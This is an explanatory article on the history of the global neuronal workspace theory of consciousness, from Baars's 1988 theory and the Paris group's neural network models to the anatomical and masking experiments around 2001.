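# Origins of the global neuronal workspace theory of consciousness

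## Baars's global workspace and the Paris models before 1998

According to the global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of a word, a face or a sound when neurons with long-range connections make information about it available to many parts of the brain at once. Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux, Michel Kerszberg and Lionel Naccache developed the theory in and around Paris from the late 1990s. They built on a psychological theory that Bernard Baars had published in 1988, and on computer models in which Dehaene and Changeux had simulated functions of the front of the brain.

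The theory addresses one narrow meaning of "consciousness" among several. This is conscious access, the passage of a particular piece of information from unconscious processing to a state in which the person can report it. In his Paris talk *Signatures of Consciousness*, Dehaene (2009) set aside the sense of self and the knowledge that one knows something, arguing that experimenters could make faster progress by studying access to simple sights and sounds.

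### Many processors and one exchange

Baars set out his theory in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, published in 1988, though the Paris papers date it to 1989. He started from the question of why the conscious part of the mind is so small when the unconscious part is so large. *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997) illustrates this mismatch with everyday examples. People can hold about seven unrelated items in mind, but only about four if they cannot rehearse them, and a listener who hears a different story in each ear can follow only one. Yet people can find the meaning of any of some 100,000 words in a fraction of a second, without being aware of the search, and can recognise thousands of pictures that they saw once and never tried to memorise.

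Baars proposed that specialised brain circuits, which he called processors, do most of the work. Each does one kind of job automatically, such as recognising colours or faces. Processors are fast and numerous and run in parallel, but they need the global workspace to share results. The workspace is a limited-capacity exchange through which unconscious processors pass information to one another. A University at Buffalo course handout, *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009), reproduces his comparisons of it to a blackboard in a classroom and to a television station. Processors compete or cooperate for access to the workspace, and those that gain it can broadcast their message to every other processor able to interpret it. Baars held that a truly distributed system has no central executive, and that different processors take control for different jobs and then hand it on. The narrowness of consciousness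 then looks less like a defect, since a message can reach the whole system only if few messages go out at a time.

To support this picture, Baars used a method he called contrastive analysis. The researcher compares two cases that are as alike as possible, except that one is conscious and the other is not, and asks what else differs. Readers can try it by saying a word inwardly and letting it fade. For about ten seconds they can still retrieve the word, so some unconscious memory must hold it, and they can compare the same word when it is conscious and when it is not. Baars gathered many such pairs, including subliminal priming, in which an unseen stimulus influences the response to a later one; skills that drop out of awareness with practice; and blindsight, in which patients with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to things they report not seeing.

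One of Baars's contrasts concerned how people combine the meanings of words. The word "set" means one thing after "tennis" and another after "tools", and readers switch between the two meanings at once. Baars knew of no experiment in which people had combined two words in this way without being conscious of them. He took this as evidence that consciousness connects processors that otherwise work alone.

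Contrasting conscious and unconscious cases can show that they differ, but it cannot by itself separate what makes a content conscious from what merely happens afterwards. Most of Baars's early evidence was also behavioural, and the theory had little influence at first. Dehaene's training had taught him that scientists could not usefully ask about consciousness, but he recalled in 2009 that Baars's book persuaded him otherwise because it broke the problem into questions simple enough to study in a laboratory.

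### The blackboard systems behind the idea

Baars took the idea of the exchange from early artificial intelligence. In the 1970s, computer scientists were looking for ways to make many specialised programs jointly solve problems that none could solve alone. Baars cited work by Raj Reddy and Allen Newell from 1974, by Lee Erman and Victor Lesser, and by Barbara Hayes-Roth. These designs were called "blackboard", "bulletin board" and "global workspace".

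Baars and James Newman, of the Colorado Neurological Institute, later described how a blackboard system works (Newman and Baars 1993). Each program posts a partial solution in a shared memory, where groups of programs compete and cooperate until one group dominates and produces a single "global message". The system broadcasts that message to all the programs, which use it as the starting point for another round. In this way, the system can make progress on a problem that is new to it or too complicated for any of its existing procedures.

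Baars (2005), in *Global workspace theory of consciousness*, credited Newell and his co-workers with first showing the usefulness of this design, and claimed the link with conscious experience as his own. Newman and Baars insisted, however, that the features they gave the conscious system (it is slow, error-prone, limited in capacity and handles one thing at a time) came from experiments on people and not from any particular computer. Engineers had shown that a shared exchange can coordinate specialists, but computer science provided no evidence about whether the brain contains one.

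### Where Baars looked for the workspace

His answer requires some anatomy. A neuron is a cell that receives signals from thousands of others, mostly through branches called dendrites, and sends its own signals along a single fibre, the axon. Most neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded sheet that covers the brain, lie in six layers, numbered from the surface inwards. The most common are pyramidal cells, which have cone-shaped bodies and excite the cells they contact. Those in layers 2 and 3 are the main source of the long axons that connect one cortical area to another. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, contributes to planning and to holding information in mind. The anterior cingulate, on the inner face of each hemisphere, becomes active during effort and after errors. The thalamus lies deep beneath the cortex and exchanges signals with nearly every cortical area. Below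 it is the brainstem, whose reticular formation helps to keep the brain awake.

Baars looked first at deep brain structures. In *A Neurobiological Interpretation of Global Workspace Theory*, Baars and Newman treated the reticular formation and certain parts of the thalamus as the most obvious candidates because damage to either abolishes waking consciousness. The argument is only half convincing. A brain needs these structures to be awake, but that does not explain why an awake person is conscious of one thing and not another.

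In *The Neuronal Workspace Model*, Changeux and Dehaene (2008) later complained that Baars had relied on the reticular formation and the thalamus and had "only casually mentioned" connections between cortical areas. That may be fair to Baars's book, but it overlooks his later work. In 1993, five years before the first Paris paper on the subject, he and Newman were already using the phrase "neural global workspace". They proposed a diffuse network running sideways through the cortex, above the level of the individual processors, and governed by three attention systems: the midbrain reticular formation, the association areas at the back of the cortex, and the prefrontal cortex. All three acted on the thalamus. The nucleus reticularis, a thin shell of cells around the thalamus, sends fibres to all the main thalamic relay nuclei and none to the cortex, so it is well placed to regulate what gets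 through.

Baars's *Neural hypotheses derived from Global Workspace Theory* (1997) gives the cortex a larger role. It proposes that the content of a conscious sight or sound depends on the sensory area for that sense, and that the senses may suppress one another in steps of about a tenth of a second. The content is then broadcast to the rest of the brain, "probably using corticocortical and corticothalamic fibers".

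Baars had a neural hypothesis that included long-range cortical connections. He named regions and pathways but said little about mechanism. Newman and Baars wrote that their subject was large integrative systems, not particular neural mechanisms. Nobody had specified which cells made up the workspace, how one content outcompeted others, or what kept it active. There was also no network that a researcher could run on a computer, damage, and compare with a patient.

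### The Paris group

Changeux came to these problems from molecular biology. At the Institut Pasteur in Paris he studied the receptors through which neurons respond to chemical signals, and in 1973 he and two colleagues proposed a theory of how experience shapes the growing brain. Development first produces more connections than the adult will keep. Activity then stabilises some of them, and the others disappear. Changeux later applied the same logic to thought, proposing that the brain keeps producing tentative "pre-representations" without waiting for the world to instruct it, and selects among them according to the results of its actions.

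Dehaene had trained in mathematics and cognitive psychology. His first model with Changeux, published with the physicist Jean-Pierre Nadal in 1987, was inspired by how birds acquire song. The model learned sequences by selection. In the early 1990s Dehaene worked in Oregon with Michael Posner, a psychologist who studied attention. With Don Tucker, they studied an electrical signal that appears on the scalp just after a person makes a mistake, and traced it to the region of the anterior cingulate. In a 2026 lecture, *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, Dehaene listed Posner among the theory's precursors because he had separated automatic processes from controlled ones and, with Marcus Raichle, had produced early brain images of people learning a task. In these images, prefrontal and cingulate activity was strong while the task was new and vanished once it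 became automatic.

Kerszberg built mathematical models of neural networks and belonged to the same molecular neurobiology laboratory at the Institut Pasteur as Changeux. Gisiger and Kerszberg (2006), in *A Model for Integrating Elementary Neural Functions into Delayed-Response Behavior*, later simulated a group of executive units that control the flow of information between vision, memory and planning. Naccache, a neurologist, came to the project through experiments with Dehaene on unconscious priming, in which numbers that people could not see still affected their responses to numbers they could see.

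Dehaene's laboratory now works at NeuroSpin, a brain-imaging centre on the Saclay campus south of Paris, but the founding papers predate both the centre and the unit he directs there. *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) lists Dehaene at Unit 334 of INSERM, the French national institute for medical research, at the Service Hospitalier Frédéric Joliot in Orsay, and his two co-authors at the Institut Pasteur. Dehaene and Naccache both gave the Orsay address in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001). According to AERES (2013), the French agency that then evaluated public research, INSERM created the Cognitive Neuroimaging Unit in January 2002. The unit began in Orsay and moved to NeuroSpin when the centre opened in January 2007.

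### Delayed response, 1989

Before they wrote about a workspace, Dehaene and Changeux spent a decade studying what the prefrontal cortex adds to behaviour. They chose tests that people and animals with prefrontal damage fail, and for each test built the smallest network that could pass it. Their 1998 paper, *Hierarchical neuronal modeling of cognitive functions*, reviewed the whole series.

In a delayed-response task, an animal sees a cue, waits while it is out of sight, and must then make the choice it indicated. The network therefore had to retain information during the wait. Its basic unit was a cluster of perhaps hundreds of neurons that excite one another strongly enough to hold either a high or a low rate of firing without further input. When a cue switches a cluster to the high rate, the cluster stays there and so serves as a short-term memory. Neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex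 show similar sustained firing during the delay.

Dehaene and Changeux arranged the clusters in two levels. The lower level linked vision to movement and turned the simulated organism towards an object with a given feature. The upper level, their stand-in for the prefrontal cortex, contained rule-coding clusters, each representing one dimension of the environment, such as position or colour. An active rule-coding cluster strengthened the lower-level connections for that dimension, so the organism behaved as if only position, or only colour, mattered.

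The network found the right rule by trial and error:

1. The rule-coding clusters fire spontaneously and inhibit one another, so that only one is active at a time.
2. The active cluster changes at random, and each change puts a different rule in control of behaviour.
3. When a response earns a reward, a chemical signal strengthens the connections of whichever cluster is active at that moment, and the rule stays in force.
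4. A negative reward destabilises all the clusters, and the random search resumes.

The model follows Changeux's theory of selection, but it selects rules instead of connections. When the modellers removed the upper level, the organism could still learn to match a sample after a delay, but in tasks that needed a rule it kept repeating the same mistake, much as patients with frontal damage do.

### Card sorting, 1991

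The next task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, depended more on changing one's mind. *[Re] The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*, a later replication of the model, explains that a person matches cards to four reference cards by colour, shape or number. The examiner does not reveal the rule and may change it without notice. The person learns only whether each match was right.

The 1991 network kept the two levels, the random generator of rules, and the selection by reward. It added an auto-evaluation loop, a circuit that could replace the external reward. Before acting, the network could try out an intended response internally and compare it with its memory of earlier trials. If the comparison predicted failure, the loop delivered a negative reward and the search moved on without an actual mistake. This gave the network an elementary form of reasoning and made it learn faster.

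Changeux and Dehaene acknowledged that the network's mental experiments were "rather simple minded". The generator could choose among only a few possibilities, and the modellers had wired in the rules beforehand, whereas a developing brain presumably has to construct its own.

### The Tower of London, 1997

The Tower of London, a puzzle that the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice introduced in 1982, required something closer to planning. The player must move three coloured beads on vertical rods of unequal length from a starting arrangement to a given goal, and gets no feedback on individual moves. All the reward therefore had to come from inside the network, which made the auto-evaluation loop, added in 1991, indispensable.

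The new model had a descending system that proposed moves and an ascending system that evaluated them. The descending system had three levels: plans, operations and gestures. An active plan unit set off a series of operations, with some random variation, and each operation set off two gestures, one pointing to a bead and the other to its destination. Meanwhile, the ascending system detected which beads could move, which were still out of place, and which could move directly to their goal positions. If a bead could move directly to its goal position, the network moved it immediately. Otherwise, the plan units started to generate tentative moves.

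The network used its goal units, which stayed active as long as beads were out of place, to evaluate tentative moves. Their total activity, *G*, roughly measured the distance to the solution, and the reward units responded to its rate of change, *dG/dt*. When a move put a bead in its place, *G* fell, which switched on the positive reward units, and the network accepted the move and stored it in working memory. If *G* rose, the negative reward units came on, and the network rejected the move and returned to an earlier stored position.

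The simulation solved problems of one, two or three direct moves without search, and worked through harder ones by internal trial and error. Its error rates and solution times were close to those of healthy people. When Dehaene and Changeux damaged the plan units or the reward units, the network still solved easy problems, but on complex ones it made moves that brought it no nearer the goal. Patients with prefrontal damage have the same selective difficulty. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lose neurons that release dopamine, also plan poorly on this test, which fits the role of the reward units.

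These agreements deserve some caution because the studies of patients came before the model, so the damaged network reproduced known deficits rather than predicting them. A riskier claim was that the brain's diffuse chemical reward systems, including dopamine, should be active while a person silently works out a problem, even without external rewards.

In their 2008 chapter, Changeux and Dehaene traced their whole approach to conscious and unconscious processing back to these three models. The models instead distinguished routine behaviour, which the lower level could manage alone, from new or changing tasks, which needed the upper level. Each upper level served a single test, with connections that its designers had chosen for that test. A workspace in Baars's sense would have to recruit whatever processors a task needed, including for tasks that no designer had foreseen.

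## The 1998 model of workspace neurons and mental effort

In November 1998, Dehaene and colleagues described a network that could learn to recruit processors for a new task without a ready-made rule for it. They noted that working out 37 − 9 takes attention and conscious effort, though the arithmetic is trivial, while people are hardly aware of the far greater computation needed to see a scene or move an arm. Effort therefore cannot simply reflect how much computing the brain has to do. They proposed that a task feels effortless when specialised processors can handle it alone, and effortful when the brain must combine processors in a way that is not yet routine.

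### Two computational spaces

The model divides the brain's work between two "computational spaces". The first consists of the processors, from early visual areas up to areas that extract meaning. Their connections are mostly short or medium in length and keep information local. The second is the workspace, a population of cortical neurons whose long excitatory axons reach similar neurons in distant areas. Five kinds of processor exchange signals with it:

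- Perceptual circuits supply the present state of the outside world, including objects and language.
- Motor circuits turn the content of the workspace into plans, actions and gestures. They include the speech areas, which is why people can report what they are conscious of.
- Long-term memory circuits, which depend on the hippocampus and its surroundings, store and retrieve past events.
- Evaluation circuits attach a positive or negative value to the current content, and so help to keep it or replace it.
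- Attention circuits strengthen or weaken the signals of particular processors, even when the person's outward behaviour does not change.

The workspace can hold only one representation at a time, whereas the processors can hold several. When one group of workspace neurons becomes active, it inhibits the rest. The Paris group later named this event ignition. The active neurons also mobilize the processors that a task needs by sending down signals that amplify some processors and suppress others. The active pattern can outlast the stimulus, but after a negative evaluation or a lapse of attention, another pattern replaces it at random, as in the Paris group's earlier models.

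### The argument from layers 2 and 3

No single brain area receives connections from all the others, so Dehaene and colleagues looked for a type of cell instead of a place. Pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 send most of the long axons between areas, including those that cross between the hemispheres. They therefore inferred that an area's contribution to the workspace should depend on the fraction of its pyramidal cells that lie in those layers.

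In 1929 the anatomist Constantin von Economo described types of cortex that differ in the thickness of their layers. The fraction is especially high in two of these types, which cover the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, and the inferior parietal cortex, further back on the side of the brain. These areas should therefore contribute most, and other areas less.

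The last step is the least secure, because cells in layers 2 and 3 also make short connections. Thick upper layers make long-range axons more likely, but their thickness doesn't measure how many there are. Dehaene and colleagues also gave a supporting role to layer 5, whose neurons link workspace cells with the thalamus. They thought these loops might help to stabilise workspace activity, but left layer 5 out of their estimate of how much each area contributes.

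### The Stroop task and the network's rules

To make the proposal explicit, they simulated the Stroop task, in which a person names the ink colour of printed colour words. If the word "blue" appears in green ink, the correct answer is "green". Most people read words much more often than they name colours, so the wrong answer comes to mind first and they have to suppress it.

The simulated network had four input units for colour words, four for ink colours and four internal units for the spoken names. Direct connections joined each word and each colour to its name, and those from words were stronger. The workspace units had random but patchy connections with the processors, in that a workspace region that received signals from a group of processor units was likely to send signals back to the same group. Each unit stood for roughly 100 real neurons.

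The activity *S* of an excitatory unit followed this rule:

S = sigmoid(S_asc × F(S_desc))

Here S_asc is the weighted sum of the unit's ordinary inputs, and S_desc is the weighted sum of the signals that descend from higher levels. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. F approaches 0 when the descending signal is strongly negative, equals 1 when there is none, and approaches 2 when it is strongly positive. Descending signals therefore multiply a unit's input instead of adding to it. Since the descending axons only excite, the model needed a class of inhibitory cells, called gating neurons, to turn the axons' signals into suppression.

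An illustrative calculation shows how attention can change which of two units is more active. Suppose the word unit has an ascending input of 2 and the colour unit an input of 1. Without top-down signals, F is 1 for both, and the word unit is more active, at 0.88 compared with 0.73 for the colour unit. If the workspace lowers F to 0.2 for the word and raises it to 1.8 for the colour, the colour unit becomes more active, at 0.86 compared with 0.60 for the word unit.

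The network learned by adjusting the connections between excitatory units after each response:

Δw = ε R S_pre (2 S_post − 1)

The change in a connection's strength, Δw, depends on a learning rate ε, the reward R (+1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error), and the activities of the sending and receiving units. After a correct answer, a connection from an active unit grows stronger if the receiving unit is more than half active, and weaker if it is less than half active. An error has the opposite effect.

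A faster rule broke up unsuccessful workspace patterns. After an error, it halved the short-term strength of every excitatory connection between two units that were both more than half active, which made the current pattern unstable. The connections then recovered a fifth of their lost strength at each step.

The vigilance signal, V, set how readily the workspace units became active. It fell by a tenth after a correct answer and rose by half the distance to 1 after an error. For example, a single error raises V from 0.2 to 0.6, and it then takes ten correct answers in a row to bring it back to about 0.21.

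### A run of 200 trials

The network first did routine tasks, such as naming a colour shown without a word or reading a word despite a conflicting ink colour. It could do these using only the direct connections, so any workspace activity was unnecessary, and vigilance soon fell.

After trial 20, the modellers switched to the Stroop task without warning. The network kept reading the words and made a series of errors. The errors raised vigilance, and changing combinations of workspace units suddenly became active. For about 30 trials the network searched, dropping patterns that led to wrong answers, until it settled on one that worked. The units in this pattern amplified the colour processors, suppressed the word processors, and excited one another strongly enough to keep the pattern active between trials.

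A period of effortful performance followed. The workspace stayed active even on the occasional trial where the word matched the ink colour. When vigilance fell after a run of correct answers, workspace activity lapsed and the network made an error, which immediately reactivated the workspace. Meanwhile, the learning rule gradually strengthened the direct connections from colours to names and weakened those from words. The lapses grew longer and caused fewer errors, until the processors could do the task by themselves and workspace activity disappeared.

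The modellers repeated the simulation with different starting connections. The network always found a suitable pattern, usually within 5 to 50 trials, though the units in it varied. They also noted that the network needed the workspace even for simple colour naming if it had to wait until the stimulus was gone to answer.

Earlier models of the Stroop task, and the Paris group's own model of card sorting, contained units that coded the relevant rule in advance. This network had none, which was a real advance towards a general-purpose workspace, but it still depended on favourable starting conditions. Its patchy connections ensured that some part of the workspace could already amplify colours and suppress words, so learning only had to select that part. The run shows that reward can select a useful combination of processors from those available. It remained unclear whether one workspace could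 do the same for many different tasks, and Dehaene and colleagues listed the variety of starting connections this would need among the problems still to solve.

Success on the Stroop task is not specific evidence for a workspace either. *Cognitive effort and active inference* (Parr, Holmes and colleagues, 2023) uses the same task to support a different account, in which effort is what it takes to overcome prior beliefs about how one would normally act. Its model generates choices, reaction times and electrical brain responses without using the 1998 architecture.

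The link to consciousness is looser still. *Apophatic science*, a critique of computer models of consciousness, argues that the simulation illustrates how a network can learn the task without explicit rules, and treats its workspace as a place where vigilance and reward signals combine with inputs. The 1998 paper itself claims only to describe the features of effortful tasks, not to describe a "conscious workspace" exhaustively. The model has no way of detecting novelty, no specialised circuits within the workspace, and no representation of the self with which the simulated organism could reflect on its own processing.

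### Predictions for brain imaging

The main prediction was that the areas active during conscious effort would be those with strong long-distance connections. The simulation also suggested that activity in these areas should be absent in routine tasks, appear suddenly when a new task begins, vary during the search, and then stay high while the task still takes effort. It should fall with practice, return sharply after an error, and persist through a delay.

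Dehaene and colleagues argued that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate fit this profile. Both areas respond to effort, and their activity fades with practice. They also stay active without any outside stimulus, during a delay or while a person does mental arithmetic. However, most of this evidence came before the simulation, as it did with the Tower of London model.

The imaging evidence and the argument from layers both suggested the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, but the argument from layers paired it with the inferior parietal cortex, while the imaging paired it with the anterior cingulate. Dehaene and colleagues could cite tracing studies in monkeys showing dense connections between the prefrontal and parietal areas and the cingulate. In a later chapter, Dehaene and his co-authors added the cingulate to the areas they considered rich in the relevant cells.

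Other predictions were riskier. If scanners became precise enough to separate the layers of the cortex, they might show different patterns of activity across the layers of the same area in automatic and effortful tasks. Electrical recordings should show a temporary rise in coordination between distant areas during effort. Single-cell recordings should reveal the gating neurons, which would be active when attention suppresses a signal, and distinguish them from the inhibitory neurons that are active during any kind of processing.

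### Is there a densely connected core?

Anatomists have since tested the idea of a long-range network much more directly. In *Cortical High-Density Counterstream Architectures*, Markov, Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues (2013) reviewed experiments on macaques in which researchers injected a dye into one area of the cortex, and the dye travelled back along axons to the cells they came from. The researchers divided the cortex into 91 areas and injected 29. They found 66% of the possible connections among those 29 areas, far more than most earlier surveys had found. Many of the newly found connections were long and sparse.

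Within this network, 17 areas formed a core with 92% of the possible connections between them, compared with 49% among the other 12 areas. The core includes dorsolateral prefrontal areas, part of the inferior parietal cortex, and part of the cingulate, much as the Paris group had expected. It also includes F5, a movement-control area that the 1998 paper had used as an example of a processor. This is compatible with the theory, in which workspace neurons are spread across areas in different proportions, but it makes the boundary between the two spaces harder to map.

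Markov and colleagues also found a simple explanation for the core. The number of axons falls exponentially with distance, by about half every 3.7 millimetres. When they generated random networks that followed this rule, a similar core appeared. The core is therefore weak evidence that the brain has a special circuit for broadcasting, since the resources that long axons require and the positions of the areas may be enough to produce it. A core that arose in this way could still serve as a workspace.

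The long connections also contain few axons. Removing the weakest 76% of the links, which were longer on average than the rest, barely changed a measure of how efficiently the whole network could transfer information. However, that measure treats the number of axons as capacity, and the reviewers speculated that a sparse connection might still coordinate distant areas.

### Which layers send the long axons?

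The evidence supports the claim about layers 2 and 3 less well than the claim about areas. In *Anatomy of hierarchy*, Markov, Vezoli and colleagues (2013) distinguished feedforward connections, which run from sensory areas towards higher ones, from feedback connections, which run the other way. The long feedforward axons come mainly from the lower part of layer 3, as the theory would suggest. But the long feedback axons come mainly from the deep layers, especially layer 6, and the upper-layer cells that send feedback mostly reach nearby areas.

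This matters because the 1998 workspace has to send signals down as well as receive them. In the simulation, the downward signals make the network name the ink instead of reading the word. The same study also found that fewer than 1% of cells in one visual area, and 2.2% in another, send axons in both directions. If the workspace exists, it probably depends on a combination of different cells, with those in the upper layers carrying results upwards and those in the deep layers doing much of the long-distance mobilization.

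Upper-layer cells may still matter a great deal for exchanges within the core. According to *A natural cortical axis connecting the outside and inside*, areas of similar structure exchange signals more evenly through upper and deep layers, while core areas project to outlying areas mainly from deep layers.

Recent studies of cell types are also mixed. *Layer 6 corticocortical neurons are a major route*, published in 2025, reports that layer 6 cells are important carriers of feedback both within and between hemispheres. By contrast, *An expanded toolbox for genetic access*, a 2026 study of mice, found that one type of lower-layer cell in the motor cortex sends far fewer axons to the opposite hemisphere than upper-layer cells do. The deep layers contain several kinds of neuron, and only some of them are good candidates for long-range communication.

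Researchers can now also trace the axon of a single prefrontal neuron across the macaque brain. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Single-Neuron Projectomes in Macaque Prefrontal Cortex Reveal Primate-Specific Connectivity Principle* (2025) describes more refined targeting than in mice. The axons have longer trunks, fewer side branches and more restricted targets, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Chinese Academy of Sciences Maps Macaque Brain Connectivity for Cognitive Function Insights*. In another macaque study, *Convergent and Divergent Connectivity Patterns of the Arcuate Fasciculus*, about 66% of the signal from tracers injected into the lower outer prefrontal cortex lay within the frontal lobe, and 18% in the temporal lobe. A single workspace neuron is thus unlikely to broadcast to the whole brain, so many neurons with different targets would have to do so together.

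### Large-scale models, layer 5 and the thalamus

Modellers have also used the tracing data to replace the patchy random wiring of the 1998 model with measured connections. Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025) simulated 40 areas of the macaque cortex in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*. They tuned the model so that one dorsolateral prefrontal area could stay active after a brief stimulus, and found that about 17 areas, mostly frontal and parietal, could do so.

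This supports the idea that real long-range wiring can sustain a distributed workspace, but the wiring alone was not sufficient. With the same connections between areas but different assumptions about the receptors and target cells, activity either persisted in every area or died out everywhere. The model also does not settle the question of layers, because it does not represent them separately.

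Other evidence supports a larger role for layer 5 than it had in the 1998 model. Klatzmann and colleagues cite touch experiments in which detection of a stimulus correlated with activity in the upper dendrites of layer 5 cells that send their axons to structures below the cortex. Such cells are central to dendritic integration theory, which Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum proposed in 2020. It holds that consciousness depends on long-range feedback reaching these cells' upper dendrites and on feedback between the thalamus and the cortex. In his 2026 lecture, Dehaene presented this theory as converging with his own, but still illustrated the workspace with large pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3.

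The Paris group has widened its anatomical claim accordingly. In *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, a review co-written with Changeux and Dehaene, Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020) keep a key role for layers 2 and 3 but add layer 5. They cite recordings from the primary visual cortex of monkeys showing that feedback had its strongest effects in layers 2, 3 and 5, and experiments in which persistent activity depended on loops through the thalamus. They take this as support for the original paper, which had mentioned both layer 5 and the thalamus. But if deep cells carry many of the signals between areas, the fraction of pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 no longer reliably indicates how much an area contributes.

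The thalamic part of the circuit is also much less well mapped. The 2026 study *Conserved and specialized features of thalamocortical wiring revealed by single-cell projection mapping* traced 708 thalamic neurons in two marmosets, including neurons from the mediodorsal nucleus, which projects to the prefrontal cortex. Earlier tracing had shown the broad layout of that projection, but not how individual neurons divide their axons among prefrontal areas.

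## The 2001 paper and the step from mental effort to conscious access

In their introduction to a 2001 special issue of *Cognition* on the neuroscience of consciousness, Dehaene and Naccache turned the 1998 model of mental effort into a theory of consciousness. In the 1998 simulation, the workspace became inactive once a task was routine, but a person who names colours without effort still sees them. A theory of conscious access therefore has to include workspace activity whenever someone can report something, however easy the task.

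### Reports as data

Dehaene and Naccache set out to find which brain states accompany people's reports that they are conscious of something. They thought this was no harder in principle than finding the brain states that accompany limb movement. Unlike a limb movement, consciousness is something people observe in themselves, so researchers have to record what people say as primary data, alongside brain measurements.

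They did not assume that the reports are accurate. For instance, after surgeons cut the connections between a patient's hemispheres, the left hemisphere may produce a plausible but false reason for something the right hemisphere did. A report of seeing floating faces is not evidence for the paranormal, but it still needs an explanation, such as misplaced activity in the brain's face circuits.

The theory rests on three empirical premises: much processing is unconscious, consciousness requires attention, and some mental operations require consciousness.

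### Unseen numbers

The group had tested the first premise in a study published in *Nature* in 1998. The study used masking, which makes a brief stimulus invisible by showing patterns just before and after it. Participants saw a target number and pressed a button with one hand if it was larger than 5 and with the other if it was smaller. Unknown to them, a masked number, called the prime, came before each target.

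Dehaene (2009), in *L’inconscient cognitif et la profondeur des opérations subliminales*, gives the sequence: a random string of letters for 71 milliseconds, the prime for 43, another string for 71, and the target for 200. The primes and targets were 1, 4, 6 and 9, written as digits or words. Halfway through, the researchers swapped which hand participants used for each response. When they asked participants directly about the primes, the answers were no better than chance.

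The primes still had an effect. *The neural bases of subliminal priming* (Dehaene, 2003) reports that people responded 24 milliseconds faster when the prime and target called for the same hand. The researchers also compared activity in the motor areas of the two hemispheres to see which hand the brain was preparing to move. Electrical recordings from the scalp showed a small preparation for the prime's hand, then a much larger one for the target's. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, also showed that the prime affected the motor areas. Because the choice of hands was arbitrary and changed midway, the unseen number had apparently passed through a series of processing steps that the instructions had only just set up.

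One objection was that the chain might not have involved the number's meaning. The same four numbers served as primes and targets, so participants could have learned to link each number's shape directly to a response hand. Richard Abrams and Anthony Greenwald had shown in 2000 that such links can form. After people had classified "smut" and "bile" as unpleasant, the unseen word "smile", built from fragments of both, primed the unpleasant response.

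Naccache and Dehaene therefore tried 2, 3, 7 and 8 as primes but never as targets. These new primes produced an effect of 10 milliseconds, compared with 22 for the old ones. This supports unconscious access to meaning, though the drop suggests that learned links may have contributed to the original effect. Dehaene listed replications by other researchers and one failure. He also pointed out that people responded faster to a 9 after an unseen 9 than after an unseen 6, although both primes call for the same hand. Digits may be a favourable case, since they are very common and have only one meaning.

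### Unseen words

In *Cerebral mechanisms of word masking and unconscious repetition priming*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2001) looked for brain responses to unseen words. They tested 37 French students: 15 in a first fMRI experiment, 12 in a version with scalp recordings, and 10 in a second fMRI experiment.

In the first experiment, four-letter nouns appeared for 29 milliseconds each within a stream of shapes and blank screens. Participants could see a word when blanks came immediately before and after it, but not when shapes did. They silently named any word they saw. The researchers used control trials without words to subtract the brain's response to the stream itself.

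Participants detected 90.2% of the visible words but 0.7% of the masked ones, and named a masked word only once. Afterwards they recognised 85.9% of the visible words. They claimed to recognise 7.1% of the masked words, about the same as the 6.0% for words that had never appeared. When they had to choose which of two words had just been masked, they were right 52.9% of the time, which did not differ reliably from chance.

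Masked words still activated the left visual cortex, including the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain that helps to recognise words. They also activated a small part of the left precentral cortex, towards the back of the frontal lobe. As a percentage of the response to visible words, the response to masked words fell from 19.0% in early visual areas to 8.6% in the fusiform gyrus and 5.2% in the precentral cortex. Scalp recordings gave similar figures for the first two stages, 23.4% and 8.3%.

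Visible words also activated parietal, prefrontal and cingulate areas, where the researchers detected no response to masked words. Activity in the fusiform gyrus was more closely correlated with activity in some distant areas when the words were visible. Only visible words produced the P3, a large electrical wave that peaked nearly half a second after the word appeared.

In the second experiment, participants classified visible words as natural or man-made. Each visible word followed an unseen one. When the two words were the same, participants were faster and their left fusiform gyrus responded less, even if one word was in capitals and the other in lower case. The brain had therefore extracted the identity of the unseen word's letters, not just their shapes.

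Dehaene and colleagues concluded that unmasking a word allowed "the ignition of a large-scale correlated cerebral assembly". But the comparison doesn't isolate consciousness. The masks cut the signal to about a fifth in early visual areas, so later areas received much less input. Participants also named only the words they saw, and some of the extra activity probably came from naming. The researchers acknowledged this second problem and called the evidence "still inconclusive".

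### Attention and the operations that need consciousness

For the second premise, Dehaene and Naccache relied on work by Arien Mack and Irvin Rock on inattentional blindness. Participants made a difficult visual judgement at one place on a screen. On a single trial, something unexpected appeared elsewhere, typically for 200 milliseconds, which is long enough to be seen easily. When asked, many participants denied having seen it. In some versions they missed even a large black circle that stayed at the centre of their gaze for 700 milliseconds. Words that people missed in this way still influenced how they later completed word fragments.

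Dehaene and Naccache argued that conspicuous things can capture attention automatically, before a person is conscious of them. They used this to explain how people can notice unexpected things even if they see only what they attend to.

Attention also affects processing that stays unconscious. Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002) varied whether participants could predict when a masked number and its target would appear. Priming occurred only when participants could focus on the right moment. Attention is therefore not sufficient for consciousness, though it may be necessary.

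Dehaene and Naccache called their third premise more speculative. They proposed that people need consciousness to hold information for more than a moment, to combine mental operations in a new way, and to start an intentional action.

An experiment by Philip Merikle, Steve Joordens and Jennifer Stolz illustrates the second of these operations. Participants classified a string of characters as red or green after the word "red" or "green" appeared. Normally people are faster when the word and the colour match. When the two conflicted on 75% of trials, participants learned to expect the opposite colour and became faster on the conflicting trials. They could do this only if they saw the word, and the normal pattern remained when it was masked. Merikle and Joordens found the same limit with words that people did not attend to, which suggests that the weak signal from a masked word does not alone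 explain the failure.

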